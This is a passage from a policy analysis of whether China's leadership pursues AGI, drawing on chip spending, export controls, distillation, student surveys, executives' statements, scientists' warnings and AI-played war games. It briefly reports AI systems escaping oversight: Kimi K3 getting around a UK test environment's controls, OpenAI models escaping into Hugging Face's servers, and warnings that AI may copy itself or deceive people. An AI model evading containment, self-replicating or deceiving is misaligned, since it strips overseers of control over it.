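| Alibaba | Over $53 billion | AI investment over three years |
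| Microsoft | About $80 billion | Capital spending on AI in 2025 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | Planned spending in 2026 |

The company figures come from testimony that Kyle Chan (2026) gave to a congressional committee in April. The four American companies plan to spend about 12 times as much in one year as Alibaba plans to spend in three. This comparison leaves out Alibaba's Chinese rivals, so the national gap is smaller.

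Chan was also the lead author of *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, which described state support at every level of the industry. He repeated to the committee his view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. American Affairs, however, concludes that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach. The spending fits that view at least as well as Chan's. Leaders might spread money across language models, robots, chips and factories because they have no interest in AGI or because they have not yet decided whether to believe in it.

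No public record shows a central Chinese programme to build AGI. Chinese leaders are running a crash programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, to make China largely self-sufficient in semiconductors. Huawei coordinates the chip factories, the state supports companies developing equipment that China cannot buy abroad, and a Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. Outsiders know a good deal about this effort, so they would probably notice an AGI programme of similar size. But the semiconductor programme could also be the first stage of an AGI programme, because leaders who wanted AGI and lacked chips would have to make chips first.

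Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups. State ownership would make it easier to turn private laboratories into a national project later, but a city government may simply want jobs and a return on its money.

### How large the shortage is

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage in computing power at between tenfold and a hundredfold. The width of that range matters, because clever engineering might make up for much of a tenfold gap but hardly for a hundredfold one. Alibaba would also gain from easier access to chips, so Lin had some reason to stress the shortage.

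Other evidence also suggests that the shortage is serious. Engineers in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. But production is growing quickly. Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026.

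Counting only the chips inside China misses part of the supply. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. This helps explain how the best Chinese models could be only "several months or more" behind American ones, in Chan's estimate, despite the difference in computing power.

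Chinese laboratories have also become very good at saving computing power. Many of their models use only a fraction of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text, and some store those numbers less precisely. Chan thinks they do this largely out of necessity. However, factories also want models that are cheap to run, so the same research would suit a government interested only in diffusion.

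Money is a second constraint, and the state has more choice over it. Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, and investors value American technology companies far more highly than Chinese ones. Beijing could finance a few laboratories much more generously, as it has financed chipmakers. Its decision not to do so suggests that frontier models are a lower priority, but the evidence is weak because the laboratories could do little with the money if nobody would sell them chips.

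### Beijing's limits on imported chips

When the United States relaxed its export controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to help China's own chip industry, Brookings reports. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether Chinese leaders expect AGI within two or three years and think the first country to build it would dominate the others. Leaders who believed both would have found the chips very hard to turn down.

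The decision to limit H200 imports is good evidence that the leadership was not in a desperate hurry, but weaker evidence of what it ultimately wants. Leaders who expect a longer contest might want AGI just as much but prefer chips that Washington cannot cut off. They would have felt vindicated on 16 November 2026, when Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Limiting H200 imports also hurt the best Chinese laboratories less than it seems, since they could still rent newer chips overseas.

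### What the armed forces buy

Military purchases might show an interest in AGI that the civilian record does not, and researchers at CSET have studied them through published contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from roughly 66,000 purchasing records that military units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. The buyers wanted practical things such as autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software to predict when equipment would fail. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were among the leading suppliers, but many younger private firms also won contracts.

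These contract records show that the Chinese armed forces were buying AI for particular jobs. They leave out secret purchases and most of what military institutes develop in-house, and an AGI project would probably be in one of those categories. A civilian company could also train a powerful model with its own money and then let the armed forces use it. The absence of AGI from the contracts is therefore very weak evidence that the military is not interested in it.

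### Rules for losing control of AI

Chinese regulators have been preparing for the possibility that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, traces this concern through a series of official frameworks. The September 2024 framework warned that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The framework issued a year later added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and reserve final decisions for users. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which resembles recursive self-improvement.

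These rules suggest that some regulators take very powerful AI seriously, but neither the rules nor *Qiushi*'s warning shows whether the leadership is trying to build it.

Frameworks also take little effort to write. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo, who attended the same Shanghai conference, was more impressed. He saw a growing network of institutions able to test advanced models, but little public evidence that the most capable institution, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could demand access to a company's model before release.

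In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the Chinese government ordered a company to withdraw a model for this kind of behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than publishing another governance framework, because the company would lose revenue and China would lose some prestige.

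### Openness and export controls

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Beijing encourages them to. Beijing has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which 29 countries joined by signing an agreement on 16 July 2026. None of them was a major Western democracy. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Graylin and colleagues set out two interpretations, that China wants to set standards before the United Nations can and that it wants to help poorer countries use AI. Graylin thinks the first correctly describes China's intentions and the second describes what the organisation will do.

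In the same publication, Kristy Loke argues that openness is a long-term commitment and implies that Chinese leaders do not see a lead of a few months as decisive. That may be true, but openness also suits a country that is behind, because a free model can attract users who would not pay for a second-best model. Beijing's actions as Chinese models catch up are therefore more informative, and it became more protective during 2026.

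In April the state planner ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The commerce ministry then led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the Shanghai conference in mid-July, laboratory leaders nevertheless told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Either these leaders did not know about the talks, officials disagreed among themselves, or the ministry was considering narrower restrictions.

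The proposal that the commerce ministry published on 16 October would control exports of 23 AI technologies, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and the interfaces that connect them to other software, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. Technology already published by developers would be exempt. The outright bans would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An analyst who had treated the ministry's earlier meetings as a decision to close Chinese AI to the world would have wrongly expected a broader draft.

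The controls show that Beijing regards some AI as too valuable or dangerous to export freely, but not that it expects AGI. The same draft covers solar power and biotechnology, and the ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves.

### Distillation of American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes this account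 to a US official.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Distillation is common and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. American companies have also documented large campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them, as Chan told Congress. The people who hid their identities presumably knew the companies would object.

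Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Such a review can show that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has spread from universities to industry, but not how much of China's progress depends on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Chan also thinks it explains only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories have published innovations that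 American researchers recognise as genuine.

Distillation also fits more than one theory of what Beijing wants. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models. That suits a policy of diffusion. Someone who wanted AGI and lacked chips would also find distillation useful because it saves computing power, but it is a poor way to reach AGI first. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

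Inferring the government's aims from companies' cost-saving choices is also a mistake. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and nobody would take this as evidence of what the White House wants.

### Telling "does not want to" from "cannot yet"

The most useful choices to observe are those that Chinese leaders would make one way if they did not want AGI and another way if they wanted it but lacked the means to build it.

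- **New chips.** If Chinese factories or a change in American policy supply many more advanced chips, officials might reserve most of them for training frontier models. That would suggest that chips had been the obstacle. If they spread them among banks, hospitals and factories instead, they probably care more about diffusion.
- **Foreign chips.** If Washington again offers chips that are better than Chinese ones, leaders in a hurry to reach AGI would let laboratories buy as many as they could. Leaders who kept the import limits would be showing that they could wait.
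- **Very large clusters.** If the government builds the clusters it is exploring under the Five-Year Plan, it could give them to one or two laboratories for months at a time or rent them out to thousands of customers.
- **Money for research without a product.** A large state grant for a frontier training run with no promised industrial use would be hard to explain as diffusion.
- **Pooling.** Beijing could make competing laboratories combine their chips and researchers. It would not need more chips to do this, and a shortage makes pooling more valuable, so the longer it leaves the laboratories to compete, the less likely it is that a lack of chips is all that holds it back.

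## Surveys, interviews and unofficial dialogues

Some of these choices are years away because they depend on chips that China does not yet have. Asking people what they want and expect is quicker than waiting for those choices. Outsiders cannot poll the Politburo, but they can question students, engineers, executives and scientists, a few of whom advise officials. Most of these people have no say in whether China would join an AI slowdown, and many have reasons not to answer candidly.

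### What Chinese students told pollsters

Polls of Chinese opinion on AI risk are rare. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each one 3 to 20 yuan.

| Statement or proposal (shortened) | For | Against |
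|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |

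The students were more optimistic about AI than Americans are. About a third of them wanted a worldwide pause, so the idea has some support in China. American polls on a similar pause found between 51 and 61 per cent in favour. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, asked a Chinese sample about pausing only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 27 per cent were in favour. But 91 per cent of its respondents wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

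The survey's exact wording matters a lot. Corvino and Li conclude from the third row that most students think cooperation is necessary for safe AI. Most of them probably meant that, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation would also have disagreed with the statement. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. But when asked which AI risk concerned them most, they gave existential risk the second-most first-choice votes. These answers are compatible, because a person can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still think that would be the worst thing it could do.

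These students do not yet run ministries and laboratories, though some of them will. The poll also predates DeepSeek's R1 and the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's servers, either of which could have changed opinions.

### Guarded answers

Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but a cautious student might not have trusted the promise. Corvino and Li identify regulation and cooperation with the United States as the two politically sensitive questions, and the majority of respondents gave the answer the government would like on both.

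The students may have answered sincerely. Government regulation of AI is popular in America too, with 82 per cent support in one 2022 poll. The students also picked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying AI risk, a politically sensitive answer in a country whose government watches people so closely. It would help to know how many of them would want the government to regulate almost anything. If 85 per cent would also support regulating an unrelated product, such as bicycles, their answer is weak evidence of their views on AI.

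Researchers can reduce the pressure with a *list experiment*, in which nobody has to reveal an answer to the sensitive question.

1. The researchers divide respondents into two groups at random.
2. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I use a chatbot every week". Each person reports how many of the four are true of them, but not which ones.
3. The second group reads the same four and a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down AI even if America does not".
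4. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of how many people agree with the sensitive statement.

If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent agree. If only 10 per cent say so when researchers ask them directly, many of the others who agree are probably being careful about what they say.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. A direct question to 1,028 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A list experiment with the same people would have a margin of about 12 points if the number of items each person reported had a standard deviation of 1, and it would need roughly 16 times as many respondents to get back to 3 points. The method is therefore useful for surveying students or engineers, but not the two dozen or so members of the Politburo.

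International surveys of AI researchers reach few people in China. In mid-2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Roughly 300 respondents, about 8 per cent of those who gave a country, worked in China. If they matched the average, about nine of them would have named existential risk, which is too few to support any claim about Chinese scientists. The questionnaire was only in English, so it would have missed researchers who are not comfortable in that language, and their views may well differ from those of colleagues who follow the American debate.

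### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Executives talk about AGI far more freely than officials do, but do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to specify which AGI and who in China. Laboratory staff who met Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 generally meant a system smart enough to do human work, and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

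DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has been the most consistent about pursuing AGI. In 2023, when the company was new, he told the Chinese business publication DarkWaves, "We're going to do AGI" (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023, in translation). In May 2026 he held a four-hour online meeting with investors. A source told the South China Morning Post that he had stressed AGI repeatedly at the meeting (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*).

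In late July, a purported transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates part of it into English. Liang has not confirmed the text, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) reported that he had suspended a second funding round. According to people familiar with the matter, he did so partly out of frustration over online reports of his comments. That frustration makes a complete invention less likely, but the transcript could still be distorted. Bloomberg had separately reported that he promised investors to pursue AGI, so his commitment to AGI has support outside the transcript, but the following details depend on the transcript.

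- **Self-improvement.** DeepSeek's next model should first be useful to DeepSeek, because it can then help to build the model after it. Liang calls this the fastest route to AGI. For now, the AI works only alongside people.
- **Speed.** AGI will arrive without any critical point, but progress may become non-linear as AI accelerates research.
- **The missing piece.** Today's models cannot keep learning as people do. Liang says nobody in the world has found a method that works.
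- **Robots.** DeepSeek will probably end up working on machines that act in the physical world, but it should solve learning first.

This amounts to recursive self-improvement, though Liang doesn't use the term. It does not quite fit the winner-takes-all race in the formal models, because Liang expects no finish line, but a lead could still grow if better models sped up research. To model Liang, an analyst would probably choose a moderate value for decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead is worth.

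According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. That is a little worrying, but it is weak evidence that he does not care about those dangers. The investors asked about revenue, chips and data, and Liang had little reason to bring up human extinction while raising 50 billion yuan.

Not every line of the transcript can be taken literally. Liang apparently told the investors that the government would not give him a single cent, yet the state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund invested in that round. ChinaTalk suggests he was reassuring the investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully.

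### Investors, staff and the public

A statement is more credible when the speaker is likely to lose something by making it. Around early 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu called believers in AGI "delusional", but a year later he said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it, as ChinaTalk recounts in its debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. Talking about AGI was thus a poor way for Liang to please some Chinese investors when he gave his 2023 interview. By 2026 such talk could help to justify a valuation of $50 billion or more, so the older interview is arguably better evidence that he means what he says about AGI. He also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the 2026 funding round, which looks like a costly signal, although the investment also kept him in control of a very valuable company.

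Other executives' statements are harder to separate from their commercial interests. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, described a path to AGI in an interview just before his company sold shares to the public. He imagined a system with a brain to understand the physical world, hands and feet to act in it, and a loop to learn from the results.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made a commercial argument for AGI. In early 2025 he said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. That September he gave a keynote called "The Path Toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) at Alibaba's annual technology conference. He called AGI "a certainty" and said AI would continue to a superintelligence that surpasses humans, according to ChinaTalk (2025), which described this as the most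 serious promotion of the idea by a major Chinese technology company so far. The transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* shows that he began by thanking software developers. In November he set out the same stages at a conference in Wuzhen and said they would require massive computing power, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. Wu may well believe his forecast, but Alibaba sells computing power to developers, so he would have a commercial reason to make it even if he did not.

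Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, spoke in January 2026 at a Beijing summit of leading developers hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks. Yao said that AI was already improving itself and that Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap, and thought OpenAI was the company most likely to make the next fundamental advance.

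In June, at a Tencent event for business customers, Yao said the most important thing was to build a long-term AGI organisation in China. He also complained that the country does too little exploratory research. The transcript in Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) is a machine translation, so the phrase "AGI-based organization" is weak evidence of what he meant. The complaint seems more informative, because it was critical of his own industry and he had made a similar one in January, when he said that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems.

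Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, came closer than the others to saying how he would respond to a slowdown. He told the January summit that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. He was quoting a conversation with his company's chatbot, but evidently agreed with it.

Outsiders seldom learn what executives tell their staff. In the leaked transcript, Liang tells investors that many people inside DeepSeek share his view of self-improvement. Because this is his own account, given to investors, it is not independent evidence of what the engineers think.

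Other business leaders are openly doubtful. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts an American interest in AGI with China's use of AI to solve practical problems. Li and Ren have commercial interests too. Huawei, for example, sells equipment to the factories and mines that would use such AI.

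### Scientists who expect AGI to come through robots

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) collects statements by Chinese scientists and executives about how to reach AGI and finds a recurring three-step theory.

1. A model learns from images and sound as well as text, and builds a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if it acts.
2. The model gets a body, usually a robot, because the physical world supplies richer training data than any simulation.
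3. The results of its actions go back into training, so that the system improves by living in the world.

Zhang Bo, who pioneered this field in China in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people, then virtual worlds and finally the physical world. The computer scientist Andrew Yao also considers robots crucial, but thinks large models will remain the foundation. Eddie Wu argues that a system trained only on existing data can't go far beyond what people have already expressed, so it needs experience of its own.

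If Chinese leaders accepted this theory, they would probably worry less about an American lead in data centres. Qian thinks the theory is popular partly because it suits a country with plenty of robots and few chips, but that many of its supporters sincerely believe it.

Qian's study shows that the idea is common among prominent people, but she did not take a random sample, so policymakers can't use the study to estimate what percentage of them hold it. She notes that Zhipu and DeepSeek are important exceptions, since Zhipu treats coding as central and DeepSeek had shown no clear interest in robots. The leaked transcript supports her on DeepSeek. Liang wants to automate research first, and ChinaTalk reports that he called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence.

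She also warns against judging a laboratory's ambitions by the words it uses. In September 2025 a state-backed institute in Shanghai announced a system that had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an American who searched their announcements for the phrase would have concluded that they were not doing it. They were probably not hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever one thinks of AGI.

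### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by Chinese officials and experts. MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. Some of the scientists are blunt about the risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or the long term. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

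These warnings are evidence that several eminent Chinese scientists fear what many American ones do, but they don't show how common the fear is. MIRI was looking for signs that China might cooperate, as the title of its document makes clear, so it had no reason to include people who dismiss the danger. Some of its quotations are also milder. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for instance, told the same panel only that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

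Many of the warnings were addressed to foreigners. China gains from appearing responsible abroad, so a warning to a Chinese audience is generally better evidence of conviction. Andrew Yao's speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai is fairly good evidence by this standard, because Chinese officials and company executives attended the conference, though foreigners did too. He said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

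### Who turns up to dialogues and visits

Visitors and dialogue participants can ask follow-up questions, which readers of transcripts cannot do. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others ranked what they wanted from Washington, and removing Chinese companies from sanctions lists came up most often. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. If officials feel the same way, distrust may be a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than any wish to reach AGI first.

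Some of what he heard was lobbying. Several people argued that if America really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners. That may be true, but the people making the argument would want the chips even if safety were not a concern.

Visitors also tend to meet people like themselves. *Topology of "China AI"* is an interview with an engineer whom its author met in Shenzhen while touring China with several American technology writers. The engineer leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies, but he also studied in California, reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong, an American forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for years. This background helps him explain Chinese AI to Americans, but it probably also makes him atypical of his colleagues.

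Such selection can badly mislead policymakers about how common a view is. Suppose 10 per cent of Chinese AI researchers are very worried about human extinction, and that worried researchers are five times as likely as others to attend a dialogue on AI safety. They will then make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 per cent, of the Chinese researchers who attend. Organisers add to the effect when they invite people who speak good English and have attended before. Now that some Chinese researchers need permission to travel, officials can also influence who attends.

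The views expressed at a meeting also depend on its subject. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helps to convene, have brought Chinese and Western scientists together to sign warnings about existential risk. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's debate said that other unofficial AI dialogues they had taken part in included more AGI sceptics than believers. Both accounts could be accurate, because people who agree to sign a warning are not representative of those who attend a general discussion of technology and security.

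### Whether these views reach officials

The best-documented case is China's AI safety association, which Singer and colleagues traced through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and executives signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That October prominent Chinese scientists joined Western ones in an open letter from Oxford, and in November China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted a counterpart, and in June 2024 several said so publicly at a Beijing conference, in response to the American physicist Max Tegmark. In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not say which risks it meant. China's counterpart, an association, made its debut at the Paris AI summit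 in February 2025.

Its main figures already had official connections. Fu Ying, who promoted the association, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held dialogues with American think tanks. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Yi Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. A dialogue with any of them is therefore more likely to reach officials than one with an equally distinguished scientist without such ties.

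Ideas from international meetings reached the Chinese government, which responded by backing an association. But the association represents China abroad and showed no sign of testing models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Officials can support an institution that worried scientists want without having the same concerns.

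Qian also cites Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025 and thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The Politburo heard from someone with that view, but may not have accepted it. In addition, Qian finds that phrases in the 2026 Five-Year Plan closely match how scientists had described the path to AGI. For example, "swarm intelligence" resembles an idea in a 2025 speech by the Tsinghua scientist Ya-Qin Zhang. This is weaker evidence, because the State Council's 2017 AI plan already used the term.

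Access to leaders does not guarantee influence over them. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping within weeks of R1's success. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate observed that the government's annual report afterwards promoted AI+, as it had the year before, and the wide use of large models in devices such as phones and computers. Nobody outside those meetings knows whether Liang tried to persuade the premier to pursue AGI, but if he did, he seems to have failed.

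### Where the specialists disagree

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he is an outlier in how seriously he takes Chinese firms' interest in AGI. He pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is AGI, and that other companies discuss self-improvement on calls with investors. But many Chinese specialists in AI governance have told Qian, or written, that DeepSeek and perhaps Zhipu are the only Chinese labs really pursuing AGI, while the others concentrate on products.

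The evidence since 2025 has increasingly supported Chorzempa's view. Liang's record is strong evidence, while Wu's speeches and Zhang's interview are weaker because both men had something to sell. Companies that seldom mention AGI are automating research, which may matter more than any of the speeches because it could lead to recursive self-improvement even if they didn't set out to achieve it.

Chorzempa added that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American work on alignment and security. This would help explain why Graylin found so little concern about loss of control among them. If American companies stopped advancing but kept publishing safety research, Chinese companies would have fewer frontier advances to copy and more help controlling the systems they already had. Chorzempa's evidence does not show whether they would then slow down without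 an order from Beijing or see their first real chance to lead.

This is consistent with what Matt Sheehan told Thompson, that China's political leaders weigh new evidence without assuming that it leads to AGI. Qian similarly calls Beijing curious about AGI rather than convinced. But she thinks believers are gaining influence, and notes that the Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. This makes it harder to argue that "AGI" in the plan means only chatbots.

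If Sheehan is right, China's leaders have no fixed belief about AGI, but they could form one quickly. R1 changed their estimate of China's position within weeks, and a serious accident or a Chinese breakthrough could change their view of AGI as quickly. Interviews from before such an event would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

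## War games and language models that play foreign leaders

When American officials can't ask China's leaders how they would respond to a crisis, they can have someone else play them. Governments have long done this in war games, and some now also use language models.

### How a human war game works

In a war game, players take *roles*, such as member of a national security council, and make *moves* by choosing what their side does next. The organisers then decide what happens as a result (*adjudication*), using fixed rules, dice, a computer model or an umpire's judgement.

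In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a game in which 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds formed 48 teams, each advising the American president.

1. In a fictional crisis set in 2026, an American carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.
2. Each team recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers vary at random how accurate the weapon is and how well its crew has trained.
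3. The president uses the weapon whatever the team advised, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties.
4. The team plans what to do about China's reaction. At random, the organisers make China either eager to escalate or content with the status quo.

China's posture changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. American decisions in a crisis may therefore depend heavily on what officials think China wants. The game could not test whether officials would be right about that, because nobody played China and the organisers wrote its part. Lamparth and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective.

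Giving the Chinese role to an American would not solve this problem. When the briefing does not cover how a Politburo member would weigh something, the player has to guess, and mirror imaging is the easiest way to do it. The player also has no superior in Beijing and no career to lose there, and usually picks from options that other Americans wrote. A player who tries to avoid mirror imaging can make the opposite mistake and play a caricature who escalates at every turn to challenge the other team. A former Chinese official would probably play the role better, but few are available.

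A game can still be good practice for the American side. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They could learn which decisions they were unprepared for, even if China would never attack that way.

### Virtual leaders at the CIA and elsewhere

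In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to The Star's reprint, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the chatbot helps analysts profile leaders and predict what they will do, which the analysts already did using spies' reports and public information. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the tool as an example of cheap and rapid deployment. The article does not explain how the CIA built the virtual leaders or mention any test of their accuracy.

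Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was gathering Chinese-language text to build a model of Chinese decision-making. She did not know whether the model would represent how the Chinese military makes decisions or only what is available online. In the summer of 2024, a programme at George Mason University planned to have congressional staff play the US National Security Council against a Chinese team run by AI.

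Some Americans suspect that China is modelling their politicians in the same way. In July 2026 Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, said that the Chinese government was deploying "digital twins" of every member of Congress. She offered no evidence, but the commentator Garely argues in *Has China cloned your congressman?* that China could easily build them, because members publish so many votes, speeches and posts. Politburo members publish far less and hold no recorded votes, so if the method works at all, it should work better for China than for the United States.

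### Building a persona

Suppose an analyst wants to ask a persona of a Chinese vice premier whether Beijing would join a slowdown in frontier AI.

To build a persona of Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the analyst starts by collecting speeches, articles and official accounts of meetings. These mostly contain what Ding wanted people to hear. Garely points out that a machine trained on public data will reproduce the public image that a politician and his advisers have manufactured. A persona built from Ding's speeches would probably repeat his opposition to unrestrained competition, whether or not he meant it. The CIA's tool could do better if it uses secret reports of what leaders say in private.

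The analyst then tells the model whom to play. If he writes that the vice premier wants China to reach AGI first, the persona will probably argue against a slowdown, and the analyst will have learned nothing beyond his own assumption. If he leaves out the vice premier's goals, the model will fill the gap from its training, much as an American player fills gaps in a briefing.

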